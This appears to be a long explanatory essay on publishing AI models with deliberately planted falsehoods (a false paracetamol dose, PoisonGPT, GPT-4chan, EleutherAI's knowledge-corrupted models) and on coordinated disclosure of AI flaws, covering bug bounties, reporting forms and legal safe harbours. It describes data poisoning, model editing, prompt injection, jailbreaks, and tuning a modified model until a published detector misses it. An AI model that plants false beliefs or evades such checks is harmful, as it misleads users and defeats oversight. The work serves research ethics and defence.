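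KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, asked why Kilcher had thought it a good idea to deploy the model on the forum, and nobody complained that the card was dishonest. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied to KCramer that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate". But the company had decided to keep the model on two conditions. The card and Kilcher's video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the box for trying the model on its page had to be disabled.

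So at this stage Hugging Face treated a good label as one of the conditions for staying on the site. But commenters pointed out that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times and could run their own bots. One of them, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed the system that medical researchers use for patients' data. Applicants describe their project and sign an agreement, and for a hospital database called MIMIC they must first pass a course in research ethics. Hugging Face hurriedly finished its gating feature and switched it on for GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards, the company stopped all downloads of the model.

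Kilcher offered to accept any warnings, registration or other conditions Hugging Face wanted. Its staff replied in *Conditions for availability*, another discussion on the page, that they would block the model indefinitely because they had found no licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research. By then, copies were on the Internet Archive, a public digital library. Kilcher had told Hugging Face about the model a few weeks before releasing it, which Mithril did not do with PoisonGPT. The staff wrote that they should have asked him to wait.

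No gate can ensure that people use a model only for research, so by that standard Hugging Face would have to block a great many models. Its decision to block GPT-4chan makes more sense given who was likely to misuse it. Someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse will learn from the model card that GPT-4chan is good at this, and will agree to whatever terms the gate sets. Someone who builds a study aid on the false paracetamol model is making a mistake, and would stop if she knew the dose was false. A gate with a clear message is much more likely to stop her than the forum abuser, so the reason for blocking GPT-4chan is not a good reason for blocking a well-labelled model with a false dose.

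Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This is a fair test, and many restrictions on research would fail it. But one commenter had a decent answer. The model was exceptionally prone to producing abuse, and anyone with the files could produce it in bulk, as Kilcher had already done with his own bots.

### How alignment researchers publish model organisms

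Researchers plant false beliefs in models for several kinds of test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, mention making a model believe that nobody is testing it, to see whether it then behaves worse, and imitating situations that don't exist yet. Other people can't check the results without the models.

EleutherAI, the group whose name Mithril imitated, has published a good example in Deep Ignorance, a collection of 18 models with 6.9 billion weights each. EleutherAI made them with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to test whether removing pages about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, from the training data keeps that knowledge out of a model. The researchers also trained two of the models further on synthetic documents, a step they call "knowledge corruption".

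The names of the two models end in "weak-knowledge-corrupted" and "strong-knowledge-corrupted". The collection's card, on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, lists each in one line of a table, with no explanation of what the corruption consists of or which statements are false. A table of test results covers 15 of the 18 models and omits both. The card's warning that the collection is for research and not for deployment applies equally to the models with no planted falsehoods.

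This is well short of a full label, but the names are better than most because any script that loads the models has to include them, and even a layperson would hesitate over "knowledge-corrupted". The models would also make a very poor study aid, because they have not been trained to follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

The false documents presumably concern the biology that the researchers were trying to keep out of the models. If the card printed every false claim beside the correct one, as it should for paracetamol, it would give readers that same information. The card could instead carry a warning not to trust anything these two models write about biology, which would be enough for anyone choosing a model.

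The Deep Ignorance card sets no conditions on access and invites people to attack the models and look for weaknesses. Like PS4CoT's card, it discloses nearly everything except the list of false answers.

Sutradhar and Roger have developed a technique that might make such a list less important. They trained a model to treat as true whatever fact the user puts between two special markers at the start of the conversation. Each training document came with the fact it was about, and the training covered up to 10,000 facts. When asked simple questions about facts that weren't in the training, the model answered 86% of the time as if the fact were true, compared with 9% for the original model. They also trained it on ordinary requests with no fact between the markers, so that it would behave normally when the user didn't supply one.

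They wanted to avoid training a new model for every falsehood. The same design would also suit a public release, because a builder who never saw the card would get the correct dose unless somebody had put the false one into the model's instructions. The planted beliefs were weaker than those of a model trained on a single fact, and the model abandoned them more often when challenged. The technique also brought no benefit in early auditing trials, since the small model they studied often acted as if it believed ordinary instructions anyway. A researcher who only needs a model to act on a falsehood during a test could use the technique, but it won't replace every model organism.

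### What each measure repairs

The table lists the main options for a researcher who has made a model with a false dose and wants to let others study it.

| Measure | Problem it repairs | What gets past it | Cost to replication | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct name, such as "false-paracetamol-dose" | A builder fetches the model by name and never sees the page | Copies with new names | None | None |
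| Full label | A reader doesn't know which answers are false | Builders who skip the card, copies without it | None, if testers keep it from the auditing tool | None |
| Machine-readable flag | Software lists or loads the model without showing the card | Software that ignores the flag | None | Some catalogues may hide the model |
| Gate with automatic approval | A builder downloads the model without meeting the warning | Shared access tokens, copies without a gate | An account and a minute's work | People can't download anonymously |
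| Notice in the model's own answers | The end user never sees a card | Further training, or an application that deletes the notice | Spoils tests of hidden behaviour | None |
| Sharing on request | People with no research purpose get the files | Recipients who pass the files on | Delays and refusals | The researcher chooses who may study the model |
| Results and method without weights | Anyone uses the model by accident | People who rebuild it on purpose | The cost of retraining, and a slightly different model | Nobody else can examine the original |

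Giving a modified model a distinct name takes so little effort that there is hardly an excuse for not doing it. A developer who loads models through a script still sees the name, and she may notice "false-paracetamol-dose" where she would have passed over "8b-sdf-v3". Mithril's surviving copy of the edited GPT-J is still called "gpt-j-6B", and a short addition marking the edit would make that name much better.

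A machine-readable tag has no effect until a program acts on it. Hugging Face already has one that works this way, "Not For All Audiences", for violent and sexual material. Visitors to a page with this tag see a pop-up and have to click before viewing the page. A tag for deliberately false models could open a similar pop-up. It would be more useful if the loading software also checked the tag and refused to load the model until the builder added a line of code confirming that she wanted it, much as npm will require developers to allow installation scripts.

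A public register could help with exact copies that have lost their model cards. 404 Media describes how volunteers saved image models that another site, Civitai, had deleted, and uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. They also built a page where people can search by a model's hash, a short code calculated from the file that is the same for every identical copy. The page shows what the model is and where to download it. This was harmful because it made it easier to find models that could produce sexual images of real people without their consent. But a register of deliberately modified models could use the same method to match a file to its warning. It would miss compressed or retrained versions, which have different hashes.

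Only a notice in the model's answers is likely to reach the student. The researcher could train the model to begin every reply with "I am a research model and some of my answers are false" or, better, to add the warning and the correct dose whenever it mentions paracetamol. Every copy of the weights would then produce the notice, at least until someone trained it away. The missing spaces in the output of PS4CoT's model accidentally serve as a similar notice.

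Many experiments, however, depend on the model not disclosing its flaw. A model that announces it in the first sentence is no use for testing an auditing tool. The researcher could publish a version with the notice and give the version without it only to people who ask. Others could still use the public version to study how the false dose affects related answers, though the notice might change those answers too.

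Withholding the weights hinders other researchers less than it seems to when the method is public. Slocum and colleagues' invented documents were cheap to make, and another laboratory could produce its own or use theirs. Somebody who wanted to do harm could do the same, but withholding the weights still removes almost all the risk from careless builders, because nobody accidentally trains a model on thousands of documents about the wrong dose of paracetamol. Hugging Face offers the same gates for datasets as for models, so the researcher could share the documents without exposing them to every program that collects training data from the web.

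Having each laboratory train its own modified models suits some projects badly. *AuditBench* is useful because people can compare their auditing tools on the same models. If the models differed, nobody could tell whether one tool had done better than another or had merely been given easier models. Retraining a model with 70 billion weights also takes equipment that many university groups don't have.

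### The case for releasing freely

Open release can be defended on security grounds as well as convenience. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) argued that security researchers learn to detect malware by reading the code of real exploits, and that removing code from public view takes this away from them. The proposal was about tools for making fake sexual images and disinformation. When a user asked whether it would affect research models, GitHub replied that it would generally allow models whose makers had removed their safety training for research, but not projects made specifically for disinformation. Most model organisms would be allowed under that distinction, since their makers don't want anyone to believe the models' falsehoods.

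Hugging Face argues more broadly that open development spreads power over AI among more people, while admitting that it gives up some control over risk. The argument applies to small releases too. If a researcher approves every request by hand, anyone who doubts his results has to ask him for the means to refute them. He may be fair, but he may also be busy, leave the field or dislike a critic. He is also more likely to turn away an independent researcher with no university address than a professor whose criticism is no more likely to be right.

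Restrictions also don't stop everyone from getting a model. GPT-4chan was downloaded more than a thousand times before it was blocked, and the people the block inconvenienced most were probably those who wanted to follow the rules. Restricting a model that gets the date of a bridge wrong has too little benefit to justify these drawbacks, so the researcher should publish it openly with a distinct name and a full label.

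The false dose is different because the danger comes mostly from people not knowing about it, and with an automatic-approval gate, most people who download from the original page would see a warning. A critic would only have to give an email address and spend a minute on the form, and the researcher couldn't refuse him the files, so the gate would reduce openness much less than manual approval. It wouldn't protect a student whose study aid runs on an ungated copy. If the experiment wouldn't work with a notice in the model's answers, the researcher should therefore publish the method and withhold these weights.

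## Reporting AI flaws: what researchers do and what is expected of them

A researcher who publishes only his method and withholds the model's weights may still have a duty to warn someone first. For example, his method of planting a false dose in a model might get past the checks that a hospital's software supplier relies on, and the supplier would want to know before attackers do. Security researchers handle such discoveries through coordinated disclosure. AI researchers and companies have adopted some of this practice, but it doesn't suit AI flaws very well.

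### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online pharmacy's website lets customers read one another's prescriptions. She would normally proceed as follows.

1. She reports the flaw privately to the pharmacy, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. She and the pharmacy agree on a date for publication. Lent and colleagues advise AI researchers to contact the people concerned 60 to 90 days before they publish.
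3. The pharmacy fixes the website.
4. She or the pharmacy publishes an account of the flaw and tells customers what to do about it.

She reports privately first because attackers can exploit a flaw soon after it is disclosed. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of their disclosure. The deadline stops the pharmacy from ignoring her indefinitely, and publication lets other pharmacies check their own websites.

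Sometimes the company responsible for a flaw no longer exists. Lent and colleagues repeat a thought experiment by the security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno and others, in which many patients have a flawed implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect the patients' right to know about their own bodies, but it would also frighten them, and nobody could repair the device. Kohno and his co-authors show that a moral philosopher could defend either publishing the flaw or withholding it. In practice, a researcher can report such a flaw privately to a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates the response to security problems.

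### Why AI flaws are harder to report and fix

Now suppose that the flaw is in a commercial chatbot, which recommends double the safe dose of paracetamol in 2% of its answers about the drug. Nobody planted the error. A researcher reports it, and an engineer at the company asks the chatbot the same question 20 times. The chance that he never sees the wrong dose is

(1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so two times out of three he will find nothing wrong. He would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error even once. The flaw in the pharmacy's website, by contrast, shows up every time someone follows the researcher's instructions.

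An engineer who sees the wrong dose may still have no line of code to correct. Lent and colleagues explain that a developer may have to retrain the model, which can be prohibitively expensive, or tell users about the problem and let them decide whether to accept it. Their example is LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training image models, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline, but that did not change the models that companies had already trained on it. Each company had to choose between retraining its model and accepting the risk.

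Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, but researchers sometimes report it to only one developer. The other affected developers then learn about it at the same time as attackers. Researchers may not even be able to work out whom to tell, because many companies build products on another company's model without disclosing it.

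Flaws in downloadable weights are the hardest to deal with. A company that runs its own chatbot can replace the model for everyone at once, but one that has released weights can only publish a corrected version. It can't change the copies on other people's computers, so the flaw will outlast any deadline. In this respect the weights are more like the medical implants than the pharmacy's website. Unlike with implants, though, most people can switch to another model fairly easily, as Lent and colleagues note, so publishing the flaw at least gives them a reason to switch.

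Coordinated disclosure also takes a good deal of people's time. AI researchers often test an attack on as many models as they can, and someone who tests 30 may have to correspond with a dozen companies. Lent and colleagues see no way to automate this, since it depends on people talking to each other.

### What researchers put in their papers

Lent and colleagues examined how researchers who attack and defend language systems deal with these problems. They searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language and computers, and chose 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. The papers covered hidden backdoors, inputs designed to make a model fail, and ways of recovering private data from models. They looked for an ethics section in each paper. If there wasn't one, they read the introduction, conclusion and limitations,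 then searched the whole text for words such as "malicious" and "contact".

In 41 of the 80 papers, the authors didn't discuss ethics. In 37%, they mentioned that somebody might misuse the work. None reported telling a developer before publishing. For 36% of the papers, there was no usable code because the link was missing, was broken or led to an empty folder.

Finding no prior reporting in 80 papers doesn't prove that nobody does it. If the papers were a random sample, a true rate of almost 4% would still produce no cases one time in 20. Some researchers may also have told a developer without mentioning it in their paper. Many attacked small models that they had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT, where a report would probably have changed little. Those who attacked OpenAI's commercial models have less of an excuse, because the company could have acted on a report.

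Outside the sample, Lent and colleagues found a good example in a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who had worked out how to extract part of a commercial language model. Carlini's team told OpenAI and released the paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) mentions a team that reported an attack on several companies' language systems and got little response. Most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

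Researchers in the survey also disagreed about whether their work was risky. Several who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, or that the work carried no risk. Another team warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it. This warning seems more realistic, and it also applies to detectors for modified models. Someone who wants to spread a false dose can keep adjusting his model and testing it with a published detector until the detector finds nothing.

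Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failing because attackers will take the trouble to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are usually too busy. This is a good argument for publishing code but a weaker one for publishing weights, which defenders can often do without. Lent and colleagues ask researchers who withhold something to explain why in the paper.

### What conferences ask of authors

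Conferences can change these habits because researchers need them to publish. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the ACL's conferences, requires every author to complete a checklist that asks whether they discussed the risks of their work, such as adversarial attacks, and whether they specified the intended use of anything they created. The guidance suggests gated release and publishing a defence along with an attack. But no question covers whether the authors told the developer of a system they attacked, so a team could complete the checklist and still publish without warning the developer.

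Authors may answer "no" to any question on the checklist if they give a reason, and the answer is not grounds for rejection. But the organisers reject papers without review when authors systematically fail to give details or reasons. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced that accepted papers at EMNLP, one of the ACL's main conferences, would include the completed checklists, and warned that misleading answers could lead to rejection. Readers of an accepted paper can therefore see what its authors told reviewers about the intended use of a modified model.

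Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, reviewers should judge a paper that raises ethical concerns by the ACL's code of ethics, not by the law of any one country. This suits an international conference, but it means a reviewer's approval doesn't show whether the research was legal.

Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, authors who expose a security vulnerability in a system should follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner. Under the same code, authors who release models should document them using a structured template and give each one a licence that states its intended use and limitations. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards, such as requiring people to accept a code of conduct before they get access.

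The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 included the code, but the organisers enforce it gently. NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for rare cases of gross violations. Ethics reviewers mostly suggest changes to the paper. By then a modified model may have been online for months, and revising the paper's discussion of risk won't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

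USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required every paper for its 2026 meeting to include an ethics appendix, normally with an analysis of how the work affected each group of people concerned. Authors also had to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical. For 2027, the conference strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical discussion, and want authors and reviewers to focus on work with new or substantial risks.

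The new rule has some merit. When every paper has an ethics statement, many will be routine, and reviewers may start to skim them as people skim routine warnings. But the rule relies on authors to recognise when their own work is unusually risky, and Lent and colleagues found that authors disagreed about this.

Both years' rules also encourage openness. USENIX accepts a paper only if its authors publicly release any code, data and models they can share. It allows "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold something from the public, and asks authors to show it to the reviewers in confidence if they can. This would work well for the paracetamol model. The reviewers could check that it behaves as the paper describes, and the researcher could explain in the paper why nobody else can download it.

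### What AI companies want to hear about

Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, and the rest accepted reports without offering money. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The first was the travel site Tripadvisor, which explicitly excluded its AI product in December 2018.

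The companies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept reports of some kinds of flaws than others. The table shows how many times Piao and colleagues found a policy accepting or excluding each kind.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data (poisoning) | 6 | 1 |
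| Text that hijacks the model's instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

A chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose would fall into the last row, or perhaps under harmful output. Companies that rejected such reports wrote that the behaviour was what they expected from a language model, that it had no measurable effect on security, or that their staff could not reproduce it consistently. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

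Companies designed bug bounties for flaws that an engineer can confirm and fix, which leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI. Piao and colleagues matched about 320 publicly reported AI incidents to companies in their sample, and 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about these problems. The incidents came from a database that depends heavily on press coverage, so it probably overrepresents the kinds that make news. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least collect these reports and watch for trends, even if they don't pay for them.

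A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them, as the company behind the coding tool Cursor has done. But researchers can't know this in advance, and those who expect no reply may post the flaw on social media instead of reporting it to the company.

OpenAI (2026) widened what it pays for in March by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. The programme covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways of evading its account controls. If a report describes outside text taking over a user's agent, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easy to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. The same threshold would be a poor rule for wrong doses, which can be dangerous even when they are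 rare. If a million people asked a chatbot about paracetamol and 2% were told to take double the correct dose, 20,000 people would have a dangerous answer.

OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks and ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting a model to be rude. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and there are specific steps that would fix it. A model that gives a wrong dose clearly meets the first condition, but the second depends on whether anyone knows how to correct one fact in a model without changing others.

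OpenAI's payments suggest that it worries most about biological misuse. Its Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, SecurityWeek reported, while a separate, private programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards on biology.

The programme also covers only OpenAI's own products. If a stranger retrained a model OpenAI had released and a builder put the retrained version into a study aid, the false dose would be in the stranger's model and the builder's product, so OpenAI would have nothing to fix, even though it had trained the original.

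Companies have separate rules for bugs that people use AI to find in ordinary software. The usual procedure suits these bugs fairly well, because somebody maintains the software and can patch it. But AI can produce a plausible report in seconds, and an engineer may need hours to find out whether it is true. Piao and colleagues judged that nine companies actively supported AI flaw reports, and two of these had rules about researchers' use of AI. One rule requires anyone who used AI in creating a report to say so.

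### Proposals for a shared system

Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields for researchers to report flaws in a standard form. The report should identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is in what a model writes, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. For example, an engineer who knows that a model gives the wrong dose in 2% of answers can tell that 20 tries may not be enough to reproduce the error.

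The proposal also includes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company, so the researcher would no longer have to guess which products run on the same model. Longpre and Appel want companies to accept anonymous reports and to consider safety and trustworthiness as well as security flaws.

Some of the same people have since built part of this. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws, run by AI companies, government agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many AI researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about the agencies that coordinate reports of software flaws.

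Their own system, FLARE-AI, uses one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already harmed anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and later questions depend on the answers. Researchers can download the finished report and send it directly, or choose from dozens of companies, agencies and databases and have the system send it to all the recipients they select. The system doesn't need to store the report, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for theft.

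Longpre and colleagues developed the form with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team revised the form in response. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The team left one kind of flaw for future work: those that spread when people train new models from old ones, as a planted false dose would.

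A shared form doesn't settle when the researcher should publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the American nonprofit adopted in August 2026 for its own tests of AI systems, has different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must meet three conditions:

1. people widely agree that it is undesirable, and others can reproduce it;
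2. attackers could use it to do concrete harm soon;
3. a specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. It handles a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as those related to biological weapons, the same way.

Most problems with what a model says are behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation and deception. Transluce decides case by case whether to tell the developer about these flaws in advance. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or only keep people from choosing a safer product.

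If a commercial chatbot gives wrong drug doses, an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing about the error, but a pharmacy student who knows can look the dose up elsewhere. Keeping the error secret for sixty days would protect the company's reputation more than its users. If a flaw helps attackers, secrecy protects users better than disclosure, especially when the flaw is in weights that people have already downloaded. Transluce allows itself to withhold details permanently in such cases if publishing them would foreseeably do more harm than good.

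The policy's weakness is that it leaves a lot to Transluce's judgement. A developer can't predict whether it will get advance notice, and two careful people could classify the same flaw differently. Still, a fixed deadline for every wrong answer a chatbot gives would be worse, because nobody could say what the developer was supposed to fix.

### Whether the law protects researchers

Researchers may also keep quiet because they fear legal trouble. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without authorisation. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. But Lent and colleagues point out that this is only guidance for prosecutors. Much of the research may still be unlawful, a later administration could change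 the guidance, and companies can still sue.

It is also unclear how far the policy covers AI research. Security research here means looking for security flaws, so it does not include asking a chatbot about paracetamol a thousand times. Someone who does that may still break the company's terms of service, which often forbid automated data collection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws, and that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

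A company can give researchers some protection by offering a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else makes a claim over authorised research (HackerOne, 2026).

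HackerOne gives every new programme its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but a company has to switch on the AI safe harbour separately. Doing so doesn't change which reports the company accepts, so a company could promise not to sue a researcher for testing its chatbot's medical advice and still refuse to review the findings. However, HackerOne holds that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith.

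The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a hospital adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot that runs on a model rented from another firm. The hospital can authorise a researcher to test the chatbot, but it can't promise that the other firm won't object to the tests. The researcher would need permission from both, and he may not know that the second firm is involved.

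Researchers' legal protection in the European Union depends largely on the country. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires each member state to appoint a team that coordinates disclosure between researchers and companies. It encourages governments not to prosecute researchers but doesn't give them immunity. Belgium has gone further since 2023 by protecting people who follow set rules, including prompt reporting. These measures were written for security flaws, so it is unclear, much as it is under the American policy, whether they cover a model's wrong or harmful answers.

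The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties for people other than researchers. Longpre and colleagues note that it mandates incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, but this obligation falls on companies, not on outsiders who find a flaw. The act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption should cover a model organism inside a laboratory, but it is less certain to cover one on a public site, where anyone can download it and put it into a product.

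### Whom the maker of a modified model should tell

Almost all of these rules are for people who find a flaw in somebody else's system. The researcher with the paracetamol model put the flaw there himself and controls the original file, so he has no owner to report it to and no patch to wait for. If the licence allows it, he doesn't need a safe harbour to alter weights on his own computer, and a company's promise not to sue him wouldn't prevent a claim by an injured student.

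The NeurIPS code comes closest to covering the researcher's release, because it deals with models that authors publish as well as flaws they expose. But it applies only to research submitted to NeurIPS, and it calls for safeguards only when there is a high risk of "misuse". That word is an awkward fit for the likely problem, since someone who builds the model into a study aid doesn't mean any harm. An author could therefore read the code honestly and conclude that the model doesn't need gated access. Under the ACL checklist, he would state the model's intended use, and the repository has its own content rules. None of these norms clearly requires him to notify anyone before he uploads the model.

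Ordinary disclosure does apply to one part of PoisonGPT, the imitated account name. It exploited a weakness in Hugging Face's site that the company could have addressed by banning deceptively similar names, as PyPI does. Mithril should have reported the weakness privately and given the company time to respond, as Unit 42 did when it told Google about the abandoned account names. Neither Hugging Face nor EleutherAI could have issued a patch against the edit to the model, because anyone who has a model's weights can change them, but both could have warned their users.

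Lent and colleagues offer the most useful advice for flaws that have no patch. They recommend making a best effort to alert the model's provider or the platform that hosts it, if necessary by posting on the model's page or emailing the people who wrote the paper about it. Their advice was meant for attacks on open models, but a researcher who plants a flaw in a model, such as a dangerous falsehood, can follow the same principle and tell the people who can act on it.

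| Whom to tell | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The repository | Before the upload | Ask for a gate, a clearer name or a delay |
| Anyone whose name or model people might confuse with his | Before the upload | Object, or warn their own users |
| People who downloaded the model through a gate | When he finds another false answer | Stop using the model |
| Makers of derivatives | When he finds their pages | Add the warning or remove the copy |
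| Companies that rent out access to the model | When they list it | Show the warning or drop the model |
| A builder who has put it into a product | As soon as he hears of it | Withdraw the product and tell its users |

This would be excessive for a harmless falsehood, such as a wrong opening date for a bridge, and is more than most researchers do now. Hugging Face had advance notice of GPT-4chan but didn't ask Kilcher to wait, so notice helps only if someone at the repository has the time and authority to act on it.

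The researcher can search for derivatives that name his model as their parent and leave a message on each page, which might take an afternoon. He will miss some copies, since people can keep them privately or post them under new names. If systems like FLARE-AI began to track models through their derivatives, one standard flaw report could go to the maker of every known copy.

If a researcher learns that a study aid already runs on his model, he should tell its builder at once that its paracetamol dose is wrong, give her the correct one, and ask her to tell her students. If she doesn't answer within a day or so, he should warn the students publicly himself, because some of them may be about to use what they learned from it. He shouldn't wait 60 days to go public, since the builder can take the study aid offline the same afternoon and an attacker gains little from hearing about the wrong dose.
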